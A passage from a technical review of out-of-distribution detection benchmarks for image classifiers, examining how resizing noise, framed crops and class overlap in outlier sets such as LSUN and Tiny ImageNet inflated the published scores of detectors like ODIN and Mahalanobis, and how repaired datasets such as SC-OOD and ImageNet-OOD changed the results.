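The detector of Lee and colleagues also reads internal features, and its Mahalanobis distance can be very sensitive to small differences. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and an image differs from the nearest class average by 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The squared distance is

$$\left(\frac{2}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^2=1+25=26$$

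The smaller difference accounts for nearly all of the distance because the second feature rarely changes. If that feature responded to fine texture, and all CIFAR photographs had similar amounts of fine texture, even light grain could place an image far from every class.

To score the intermediate layers, Lee and colleagues first average each channel over positions, which discards the layout of the image, much as a Gram matrix does. They then combine the layer scores M_l(x) in a weighted sum:

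$$M(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l\,M_l(x)$$

They also alter each image slightly before scoring it, as ODIN does, but in the direction that raises the Mahalanobis score. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers, FPR95 was 45.5% using only the final features and unaltered images. Adding the other layers lowered it to 8.6%, altering the images instead lowered it to 7.7%, and doing both lowered it to 3.6%. The earlier layers evidently carried useful information about SVHN, but this test cannot show whether that information came from the digits or their plain backgrounds.

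The weights α_l make this detector a likely candidate for exploiting processing faults. A logistic regression fits them to separate samples of ID images and outliers. In the usual benchmark procedure, these outliers come from the same OOD dataset as the test images. If grain separates the two samples well in an early layer, the regression will give that layer a large weight.

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, by Engkarat Techapanurak, Masanori Suganuma and Takayuki Okatani, contains some indirect evidence. They tuned the Mahalanobis detector on one outlier set and tested it on another, using a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The best tuning sets for detecting resized Tiny ImageNet included iSUN, resized LSUN and Gaussian noise. The best for detecting Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing pictures) were MNIST and notMNIST (greyscale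 digits and letters).

Tuning on Gaussian noise cannot have given the detector any information about the contents of Tiny ImageNet. The result suggests that the two sets share some low-level property, possibly noise from resizing. Running the Mahalanobis detector on smoothly shrunk scenes would test this directly. Anirudh and Thiagarajan included neither this detector nor ODIN in their interpolation experiment, so its results do not show how much either one depended on such noise.

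### The same detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Anirudh and Thiagarajan tested both detectors on a dataset pair without the resizing problem, using CIFAR-100 as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and vice versa. The table gives FPR95 in percent for ResNet-34.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| ODIN | 58.0 | 81.3 |
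| Energy | 47.5 | 80.9 |
| Gram matrix | 59.8 | 83.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.4 | 79.8 |
| AMP | 43.5 | 82.5 |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the Gram-matrix detector missed 1.8% of the subsampled scenes, 46% to 49% of the smoothed scenes, and 59.8% of the CIFAR-100 images. The smoothed scenes were thus much closer in difficulty to CIFAR-100 than to the subsampled scenes. The detector's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 83.6%, below the baseline's 86.4%. Sastry and Oore had acknowledged this weakness and recommended the method for outliers that lie far from the training data.

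With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, all six detectors missed between 80% and 83% of the outliers, which were new animals and vehicles from the same collection. The four detectors in the interpolation experiment missed between 72% and 85% of the LSUN rooms and buildings once smoother resizing had removed the grain. The LSUN scenes were therefore about as hard to detect as the animals and vehicles.

### The black frame on the cropped images

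Techapanurak and colleagues found a black frame, two pixels wide, around every image in ODIN's two cropped sets. The files measured 36×36 pixels instead of 32×32, which suggested to them that the frame was a mistake. The frame takes up 272 of the 1,296 pixels in each file, or 21%.

They noted that a framed picture is still a legitimate outlier, since any image can be one, but argued that the frame must make detection easier. To measure the effect, they removed the frame and tested the softmax baseline, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and their own method on both versions. Their method scores an image by the highest cosine similarity between the image's final features and the weights for each class, and it has no settings to tune. They tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector separately for each outlier set.

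The table gives AUROC in percent with the frame and then without it, averaged over five training runs.

| Network and ID dataset | Cropped set | Baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 94.9 → 93.3 | 98.8 → 96.7 | 94.5 → 97.4 | 98.9 → 98.7 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.6 → 93.7 | 98.5 → 96.4 | 89.1 → 93.6 | 99.1 → 98.8 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 83.7 → 79.3 | 94.5 → 88.5 | 93.0 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.3 |
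| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.9 → 78.5 | 94.7 → 87.9 | 91.7 → 85.4 | 96.7 → 95.5 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 93.9 → 91.8 | 95.9 → 92.2 | 96.0 → 98.5 | 98.4 → 98.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 95.4 → 93.7 | 97.2 → 95.1 | 92.7 → 96.9 | 99.2 → 99.0 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 84.5 → 80.9 | 91.7 → 87.1 | 92.6 → 96.5 | 96.8 → 95.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 81.9 → 79.2 | 91.8 → 88.1 | 80.5 → 91.1 | 96.1 → 94.9 |

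ODIN's AUROC fell in all eight comparisons. The largest drop, from 94.72% to 87.89%, was on cropped LSUN with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. The baseline, the simplest score, also fell every time, by about 2 to 4 points, so it too had benefited from the frame. The cosine method fell by at most about one point.

The change in ODIN's error rate was more striking. Techapanurak and colleagues report accuracy at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. They weight ID and OOD images equally, so FPR95 can be calculated from that accuracy. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN's FPR95 rose from about 27% to 48% on cropped LSUN and from about 25% to 48% on cropped Tiny ImageNet. On the three resized sets, it was between 42% and 46%.

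These figures cast doubt on Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the cropped sets were easier for a CIFAR-100 classifier because a patch lacks the layout of a whole photograph. In the retest, the cropped sets were easier only when they still had their frames. The Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

The frame did not make detection easier for every method. When it was removed, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose in seven of the eight comparisons. One rise was more than 10 points, and another was only 0.2. In the remaining comparison, cropped LSUN with the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC fell by about 6 points.

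Techapanurak and colleagues do not explain the improvement. The frame may have offset another peculiarity of the cropped images. Most cropped LSUN patches have little structure, so channels that respond to edges should have unusually low averages. A black frame adds a strong edge around the patch and could bring those averages closer to those of a normal photograph. This would fit with the gains being larger on LSUN than on Tiny ImageNet in three of the four settings, but not with the fall in the fourth.

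The frame also affected a leave-out ensemble, which combines five networks, each trained with some of the ID classes held out as artificial outliers. With DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC on cropped LSUN fell from 97.1% to 90.8%. The experiment did not include the Gram-matrix detector or the energy score, so the frame may have affected their published results on the cropped sets by an amount nobody has measured.

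The frame may also have contributed to the large distances that Liang and colleagues measured between the cropped sets and CIFAR-100, though this is an inference. A pixel-by-pixel comparison requires images of equal size, so they must have resized or trimmed the 36×36 files first, or measured the patches before the frame was added. If they shrank the framed files to 32×32, the dark border shared by every cropped image would have increased the measured distance. If they trimmed the files or used unframed patches, the frame had no effect.

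## Tests in which only the object class is new

Cleaning an outlier set's files removes grain and frames, but not every difference between two collections of photographs. A stricter test draws the ID and OOD images from the same dataset. Researchers train a classifier on some of its classes and use the rest as outliers, so both groups have the same collectors, resizing and compression. Crude pixel measures then barely separate the two groups. Total variation, for example, scored close to chance on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Some low-level clues may remain, such as the blue water and sky usually seen around ships, but these come from the subject rather than from how the files were prepared.

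### CIFAR-100 split into 80 and 20 classes

The ODIN paper already included such a test. Liang and colleagues randomly split CIFAR-100 into 80 training classes (CIFAR-80) and 20 outlier classes (CIFAR-20). They also tested the CIFAR-80 networks on the usual outlier sets, so the results are directly comparable. The table gives the DenseNet's FPR95 in percent, with the temperature T and step size ε that worked best for ODIN on each set.

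| Outlier set | Baseline | ODIN | T | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 84.1 | 81.1 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 84.4 | 46.3 | 1000 | 0.0022 |
| LSUN, resized | 84.9 | 45.9 | 1000 | 0.0020 |
| iSUN | 86.1 | 50.2 | 1000 | 0.0020 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 72.9 | 22.7 | 1000 | 0.0020 |
| LSUN, cropped | 67.1 | 20.9 | 1000 | 0.0036 |

The softmax baseline missed about the same share of CIFAR-20 as of the three resized sets. ODIN's adjustments lowered that share by 36 to 39 percentage points on the resized sets but by only 3 points on CIFAR-20. With two Wide ResNets, the improvements on CIFAR-20 were 2 and 4 points.

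The best version of ODIN for the 20 new classes was almost the same as the plain baseline. It used a temperature of 1, which means no temperature scaling, and a perturbation size of 0.0002, the smallest non-zero value in the search.

ODIN did help on at least one test of this kind. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, it lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2%. With the datasets swapped, it made almost no difference (81.8% against 81.4%).

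Liang and colleagues expected CIFAR-20 to be very hard because its images closely resemble the training images. For example, they showed that a red pepper from CIFAR-20 and an apple from CIFAR-80 produced similar network outputs. This similarity in what the images depict could explain the poor result without any processing faults.

### The case for tolerating covariate shift

In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville argued that same-source tests should be the default. In their view, a detector should tolerate changes in factors such as the camera or image compression and flag changes in the object's identity.

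Which changes matter depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should still recognise the bed. If the kitchen made the object classifier less confident, the classifier would have learned a bias about where beds belong.

Ahmed and Courville supported the argument with practical cases. An app that identifies wildlife should refer a photograph of an unknown species to an expert, and a diagnostic tool should detect a disease it was not trained on.

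Most researchers have accepted the emphasis on semantic shift, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The survey also mentions a minority who want detectors to reject covariate shift too, because it often makes classifiers less accurate.

### Holding out one class at a time

For each class in a dataset, Ahmed and Courville trained a classifier on the other classes and used the held-out class as the outlier. They preferred this to a single split, such as CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20, because one choice of outlier classes might happen to favor a particular method.

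They ran the test on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a similar ten-class dataset with larger images. To test finer distinctions, they also used five groups of related ImageNet classes, including 12 classes of hound dog and six of spider. They measured average precision because they assumed that real anomalies are rare and that finding them matters more than avoiding false alarms. The table gives the averages in percent.

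| Dataset | Random scores | Softmax baseline | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 36.6 |
| STL-10 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 22.3 |
| Hound dogs | 8.3 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Cars | 10.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Snakes | 11.1 | 18.6 | 19.2 |
| Spiders | 16.7 | 21.2 | 24.2 |
| Fungi | 16.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 |

These figures can't be compared directly with AUROC scores above 90%, because average precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how common the outliers are. Suppose the scores of ID and OOD images follow bell curves of equal width, with centres one standard deviation apart. AUROC is then 76%. Average precision is about 75% if the groups are equally large, but only about 26% if one image in twelve is an outlier, as in the hound-dog test. The softmax baseline's 24% on hound dogs could therefore correspond to an AUROC in the mid-70s.

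Random scores are a better basis for comparison. The baseline's average precision was nearly three times the random figure for hound dogs but only about 1.3 times for spiders. Part of the difficulty was that the spider classifiers correctly labelled only 68% of images from the classes they had learned, so many familiar spiders probably received low confidence too.

Results also varied widely within CIFAR-10. The baseline's average precision was 49.1% when deer were the missing class but 14.1% when automobiles were, perhaps because the classifier confidently labelled many automobiles as trucks.

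ODIN scored about 0.6 to 3 points above the baseline on the seven datasets. Ahmed and Courville used one small step size for all of them because tuning on examples of the anomaly would be unrealistic. Their results therefore show how ODIN performs without advance knowledge of the outliers, rather than the best it could achieve with tuning.

On CIFAR-10, training the network to also predict how far an image had been rotated improved detection more than ODIN did, raising the softmax baseline's average precision from 34.9% to 40.2%. Hiding part of each training image raised classification accuracy slightly but lowered average precision to 34.4%, so a more accurate classifier was not always a better detector.

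### Separating new classes from new styles

Same-source tests remove covariate shift but do not show how strongly a detector would react to it. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) varied object class and visual style separately, using DomainNet, which contains the same 345 object classes in several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes. The outliers were photographs of the other 172 classes, sketches of the familiar classes, sketches of the other classes, and similar sets in further styles.

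The table gives AUROC in percent for methods tuned without outliers. The last column shows the researchers' own method, DeConf-C, which divides each class score by a learned quantity during training. For detection, it uses the largest class score before division.

| OOD images | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
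| Sketches, familiar classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches, new classes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Quick drawings, familiar classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
| Quick drawings, new classes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |

All three of the more elaborate methods did worse than the baseline on photographs of new classes, but ODIN and DeConf-C did better than the baseline on sketches of familiar classes. The quick drawings show most clearly how much a change of style can contribute: ODIN scored 96.4% when only the style was new and 96.9% when the classes were new too. A reader who saw only the second score might conclude that ODIN was very good at recognising new objects.

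The softmax baseline scored about the same for new classes in photographs as for familiar classes in sketches, so not every detector was more sensitive to a change in style than to a new class.

Hsu and colleagues also ran the older benchmark with a CIFAR-100 DenseNet and resized LSUN, and measured an AUROC of 78.2% for the baseline, 93.0% for ODIN, 96.6% for the Mahalanobis detector and 98.7% for DeConf-C. The ranking on new classes in DomainNet photographs was almost the reverse. The networks and image sizes also differed, so resizing noise may not be the only reason, but the older benchmark was a poor guide to which method would work best on new classes.

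### ImageNet-OOD

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a larger test of new classes. The usual ImageNet training set contains 1,000 classes from a collection of about 21,000. The researchers took their outliers from the remaining classes, so these photographs shared a source and a collection process with the training images.

Most of the work went into making sure that the classes were new. ImageNet arranges its labels in a hierarchy, and the researchers removed every class above or below a training class. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes the training class "ice cream". They also removed all organisms, which are categorized inconsistently in the hierarchy. Some different labels describe nearly identical pictures, such as violins and violas, so the researchers spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand and another six checking images. The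 final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives average AUROC in percent for six of the detectors. OpenImage-O is an earlier outlier set from a different source. In the last column, the ID images are from ImageNet-R, which shows familiar ImageNet classes in artistic styles, and the outliers are still from ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
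|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B (altered activations) | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |

ASH-B beat the baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trailed it slightly on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beat the baseline by as much as one point. Every value in the last column is below 50%, so more often than not the detectors ranked an artwork of a familiar object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of a new one. The baseline made this mistake least often.

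Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested whether artworks are easier to detect than new objects only because they lie further from the training photographs. They used the features of a separately trained network to measure each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet photograph, and compared artworks and new objects at similar distances. Energy, ViM and a detector called ReAct still detected the artworks more easily.

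They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so AUROC should be 50% for any outlier set. It was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but above 50% for blurred photographs and below 50% for noisy ones. The detectors could therefore respond to blur and noise even when the network had learned nothing.

### Grading both shifts

A different experiment suggests that detectors depend mainly on semantic shift. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that no sharp line separates familiar from unfamiliar content, so they graded images from the 21,000-class ImageNet collection by their distance from the training photographs. They split the features of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common form, into one half for subject and one for appearance, and used each half to define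 eight levels of shift.

For most of the detectors tested, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points between the lowest and highest levels of semantic shift. The softmax baseline's AUROC rose about 5.6 points with each level of semantic shift and fell about 2 points with each level of covariate shift, so a larger change in appearance made new objects slightly harder for it to detect.

The disagreement with ImageNet-OOD probably comes from the range of styles. Few images in the ImageNet collection differ drastically in style from the training photographs, whereas all those in ImageNet-R do. Long and colleagues generated pictures in stronger styles, such as paper cut-outs, and many detectors flagged them more often as the style became more extreme. For the Mahalanobis detector, one level of covariate shift then had slightly more effect than one level of semantic shift (2.9 points against 2.7), but the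 two scales have no common unit, so their steps are only roughly comparable.

### When the aim is to catch errors

The argument for tolerating covariate shift holds only if the classifier stays accurate under that shift, which it often does not. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognise 300 DomainNet objects in five styles and then tested it on the same objects in a sixth. When the new style was quick drawings, accuracy was only 14.5%, compared with 69.4% for familiar styles. A user would want a warning about most of those drawings, even though they show familiar objects.

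The softmax baseline gave such warnings fairly selectively. Its AUROC for separating the new style from the familiar ones was 80.4% for quick drawings but only 53.0% for clip art, which the network classified with 61.7% accuracy. A detector based on distances to the nearest training features reached 73.7% on clip art, so it would have given more unnecessary warnings.

To test error detection, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky treated correctly classified images as ID, and misclassified images and new classes as OOD. With ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD images, the softmax baseline's AUROC was 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the largest logit and 83.1% for energy. When ImageNet-R artworks replaced the ImageNet photographs, the baseline's lead over energy grew to almost 10 points. The largest logit had a small advantage at detecting new classes because it ranked misclassified photographs of familiar classes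 as more ID, whereas an error detector should flag them.

The ODIN paper reports similar evidence that low scores can be useful. At a threshold that accepted 80% of ID images, a DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

Flagging a grainy LSUN bedroom as an outlier was correct on the early dataset pairs, whatever the reason, because a CIFAR-10 classifier could not label it correctly. But a detector that relied on grain would presumably also reject a grainy frog that the classifier recognised. That mistake could not lower the detector's score on these pairs, because their ID images had no such grain. Tiny ImageNet contained some classes that are also in CIFAR-10, but the benchmark counted their images as outliers.

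ODIN's success on resized files did not demonstrate a general ability to tell two distributions apart. It accepted 81% of the images in CIFAR-20, which also comes from a different distribution than CIFAR-80. This result weakens another defence of relying on resizing noise, that Liang and colleagues' original definition lets a detector use any difference between distributions.

### Why a classifier can miss a new class

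Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better benchmarks cannot solve the underlying problem, because a classifier learns features that separate its training classes, and these may not distinguish a new class. They trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 classes airplane, cat and truck, and used dogs as outliers. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%.

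Long and colleagues derived a similar limit for a simplified linear classifier. If the images of class i cluster around a centre μ_i, the trained classifier responds only to directions in the space

$$\mathcal{S}=\mathrm{span}\{\mu_i-\mu_j\}$$

Suppose cats cluster around (1, 0) and trucks around (−1, 0). They differ only along the first axis, so after training the second axis does not affect the output. Dogs centred on (1, 3) then produce the same outputs as cats, however large their second coordinate is.

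In this model, a covariate shift outside the space S would also go undetected, but real networks are less selective. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the best of ten detectors separated corrupted images of familiar classes from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 86.2%. A real classifier can therefore be sensitive to noise even when it is insensitive to a new object.

A model's features sometimes contain the information needed to recognise a new class, but it is hard to find. When Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis detector only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from a particular outlier set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. Choosing those directions required access to the outliers, and the best choice for one set worked less well on others. Detectors tuned on outliers in the early benchmarks had a similar advantage.

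Larger models can do much better. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues cite an AUROC of about 96% for a Vision Transformer with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, compared with 76.1% for the softmax baseline with Liang and colleagues' DenseNet. The transformer had already trained on another image collection, which probably included many of the CIFAR-10 objects, so the classes were not entirely new to it. Still, the result shows that the images contain enough information to tell the two datasets' classes apart.

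### How much depends on the distance between classes

Classes from one dataset are often similar, so a detector may do badly on a same-source test because an apple resembles a red pepper, not because the test lacks resizing noise. Long and colleagues provide a direct check. They trained a classifier on 100 ImageNet dog classes and tested it on two sets of outliers from ImageNet: 26 other dog classes and 20 classes of other objects. The table gives AUROC in percent.

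| Detector | New dog classes | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 74.0 | 95.2 |
| ODIN | 75.4 | 96.5 |
| Energy | 76.2 | 97.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.4 | 98.0 |

All the images came from the same collection, yet AUROC was more than 20 points higher for the other objects. A low score on CIFAR-20 or hound dogs therefore does not prove that earlier high scores depended on artifacts, and a detector can score above 95% even when all the images were processed the same way. LSUN's rooms and buildings are also very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so they should be easier to detect than CIFAR-100 for that reason alone.

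Detection also depends on how the training images are labeled. When Long and colleagues merged the 100 dog classes into one and trained the network on that class and 99 other object classes, the softmax baseline's AUROC on the new dog classes fell to 51.4%.

Class distance is a less convincing explanation for ODIN's results on CIFAR-80. If class distance alone made resized LSUN easier than CIFAR-20, the softmax baseline should also have scored higher on resized LSUN, but its AUROC was nearly the same on both (77.5% and 76.6%). ODIN added 14.3 points on resized LSUN and 1.2 on CIFAR-20. In the dog experiment, where every image had the same source, ODIN's gain over the baseline was almost equal for distant and close classes (1.3 and 1.4 points).

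That comparison is only suggestive, because the networks and image sizes differed and there was little room for improvement above 95%. The interpolation experiment on LSUN avoids the problem by changing only how the images were resized. The scenes stayed equally distant from the CIFAR classes, so closer classes cannot explain the Gram-matrix detector's large drops in performance. No equivalent result exists for ODIN, so it remains uncertain how much resizing noise contributed to its scores.

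## Repaired datasets and how far they were adopted

Careless resizing had left noise in many images in the early outlier sets, and some images showed objects that the classifier had been trained to recognise. From 2020 on, several groups rebuilt or replaced the sets to fix one or both of these faults.

### LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX)

Tack and colleagues made the first repaired datasets after finding the noise in ODIN's files. For LSUN (FIX), they drew 1,000 random images from each of ten scene classes in LSUN's training set. For ImageNet (FIX), they drew 10,000 images from ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, leaving out the classes airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10.

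Both repaired datasets were made by shrinking the images with the resize function in torchvision, PyTorch's image library. For ordinary image files, this function uses PIL's bilinear filter, which smooths the image as it shrinks it.

The photographs are also new. The change in content is probably small for LSUN, because both versions consist of 10,000 pictures of similar scenes. It is larger for ImageNet, where the old set covers 200 classes and the new one covers 26.

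The table gives AUROC in percent, as reported by Tack and colleagues. All results use CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and a ResNet-18. CSI, their own method, trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture while treating rotated copies as different pictures.

| Detector | Uses class labels | LSUN, resized | LSUN (FIX) | Tiny ImageNet, resized | ImageNet (FIX) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
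| Rotation | No | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| Rotation and translation | No | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 | 82.3 |
| GOAD | No | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 83.3 | 77.2 |
| CSI | No | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| Softmax baseline | Yes | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 85.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | Yes | 92.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| CSI with labels | Yes | 96.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 |

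Every detector scored lower on the repaired sets. On LSUN, the detectors that learn without class labels lost 7 to 12 points and the others lost 1 to 4. The three earlier label-free methods (the first three rows) all beat the softmax baseline on the old Tiny ImageNet files but trailed it on ImageNet (FIX), so the old files gave a misleading comparison between these methods and an ordinary classifier.

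The repair also brought LSUN close to CIFAR-100 in difficulty. Each of the seven detectors scored 4 to 12 points higher on the old LSUN files than on CIFAR-100. On LSUN (FIX), all seven scored within about 3 points of their CIFAR-100 results.

In 2021, Cho and colleagues used both repaired sets to test ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector with a ResNet-34. ODIN's large advantage on resized LSUN did not carry over to this test. It did slightly worse than the softmax baseline on both LSUN (FIX) (83.2% against 84.3%) and ImageNet (FIX) (87.7% against 88.0%). The Mahalanobis detector beat the baseline by about 3 to 4 points, scoring 87.9% on LSUN (FIX) and 90.9% on ImageNet (FIX). These figures can't be used to work out how much either method lost through the repair, because Cho and colleagues give no results on the old files and their networks differ from Liang and colleagues'.

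### Familiar objects among the outliers

Smoother resizing does not fix the other fault, the overlap in classes between the datasets. Tiny ImageNet includes six dog breeds and three kinds of cat, and the early benchmarks required a CIFAR-10 detector to flag all of them as out-of-distribution. Yang and colleagues set out to find every such image for their benchmark, semantically coherent OOD detection (SC-OOD). They first picked out whole classes that match a CIFAR class, then searched the remaining images for objects from CIFAR classes under unrelated labels, such as a dog sitting in a bucket.

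| Outlier set | Images | Show a CIFAR-10 class | Show a CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

LSUN barely overlaps with CIFAR-10, but nearly a quarter of its scenes overlap with CIFAR-100, which has classes for beds and other things found in rooms and streets.

These counts put a limit on how well a detector could do on the old benchmark if it judged images only by class. Suppose a share q of the outliers show familiar classes. An ideal detector would flag all the other outliers and treat the familiar ones exactly like ID images. Its scores would be

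$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\frac{q}{2},\qquad \mathrm{FPR95}=0.95\,q$$

For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, q is about 0.12, so the ideal detector would have an AUROC of 94% and an FPR95 of 11.5%. For CIFAR-100 and LSUN, the figures are 88% and 23%.

Published results were better than this. Liang and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 7.5% for ODIN on resized Tiny ImageNet with a CIFAR-10 DenseNet. Lee and colleagues reported 9.1% for the Mahalanobis detector on resized LSUN with a CIFAR-100 ResNet, which means the detector accepted about 910 of the 10,000 scenes. If 2,429 scenes showed familiar classes, it must have flagged at least 1,500 of them, or more than 60%. It flagged only 5% of CIFAR-100's own test images, so it was responding to something other than whether the class was new.

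That something may not have been resizing noise, since a bed in a wide view of a bedroom may look unlike the beds in CIFAR-100. But a classifier can apparently still recognise such scenes, at least when they are smoothly resized. Yang and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 was 76.65% accurate on CIFAR-100's test images and 76.10% accurate on those images and the 2,429 LSUN scenes combined, which implies about 74% on the scenes alone.

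The same calculation gives a different result for Tiny ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy on its own test set correctly labelled about 72% of the 1,207 familiar Tiny ImageNet pictures. Yang and colleagues call the covariate shift between the two datasets negligible, but it lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points. A user might reasonably want a warning about some of these pictures.

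### How SC-OOD separates the two faults

SC-OOD counts the familiar pictures as ID, so a detector has to accept them. It also replaces nearest-neighbour interpolation with bilinear. Yang and colleagues made these changes to the Tiny ImageNet test one at a time and reported the results for each step. The table gives FPR95 in percent with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. MCD is Yu and Aizawa's method, and UDG is Yang and colleagues' own.

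| Detector | Test images, nearest-neighbour | Validation images, nearest-neighbour | Validation images, bilinear | Bilinear and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.5 | 14.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Energy | 1.6 | 22.8 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
| MCD | 0.0 | 59.1 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| UDG | 12.3 | 18.3 | 43.7 | 48.3 |

The second and third columns of figures use the same photographs and differ only in interpolation. Anirudh and Thiagarajan had made the same comparison with LSUN scenes but had left out ODIN. Here ODIN's FPR95 rose by nearly 36 points from the second column to the third. If its settings and threshold stayed the same, at least 3,500 of the 10,000 pictures went from flagged to accepted because of smoother resizing. ODIN also lost its lead over the energy score. This is the most direct evidence that ODIN relied on resizing noise, though it covers only one dataset pair. It also leaves out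 the softmax baseline, so it can't show how much of ODIN's improvement over that baseline came from the noise.

The starting figure for ODIN also calls for some caution, because Yang and colleagues measured 0.46% on the old test images, while Liang and colleagues reported 7.5% for the same kind of network. The two groups evidently ran different tests, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two interpolation methods.

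MCD failed before the resizing method changed. Its FPR95 rose from almost zero to 59.1% when Yang and colleagues replaced the test images with validation images from the same 200 classes, still shrunk with nearest-neighbour interpolation. MCD trains on the test images, so the released model had probably learned to recognise those particular images or files. Smoother resizing made little further difference.

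Relabelling the familiar pictures raised FPR95 by another 5 to 7 points, but AUROC changed by no more than half a point for any of the four detectors. Yang and colleagues describe this step as further damage to performance, which is true only of FPR95. The reason lies in how the two metrics treat a small group of difficult ID images. An imaginary detector that recognised only which dataset an image came from makes this clear. It would give all 10,000 CIFAR images high scores and rank the Tiny ImageNet pictures at random below them. After relabelling there are 11,207 ID images, and accepting 95% of them means accepting about 647 of the 1,207 familiar Tiny ImageNet pictures. The threshold would then also let through the same share of the real outliers:

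$$\mathrm{FPR95}=\frac{647}{1207}\approx 54\%,\qquad \mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{10000+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1207}{11207}\approx 94.6\%$$

The hypothetical detector would still have a high AUROC even though it uses no class information. FPR95 is therefore more informative than AUROC on SC-OOD, and relabelling would be a weak repair if the resizing noise remained.

The full benchmark for each CIFAR dataset uses six outlier sets: textures, SVHN, the other CIFAR dataset, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and Places365. The next table gives the averages for a ResNet-18, in percent.

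| Detector | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 58.3 | 89.3 | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| ODIN | 52.0 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 78.0 |
| Energy | 50.0 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| Outlier Exposure | 50.5 | 88.9 | 80.1 | 78.5 |
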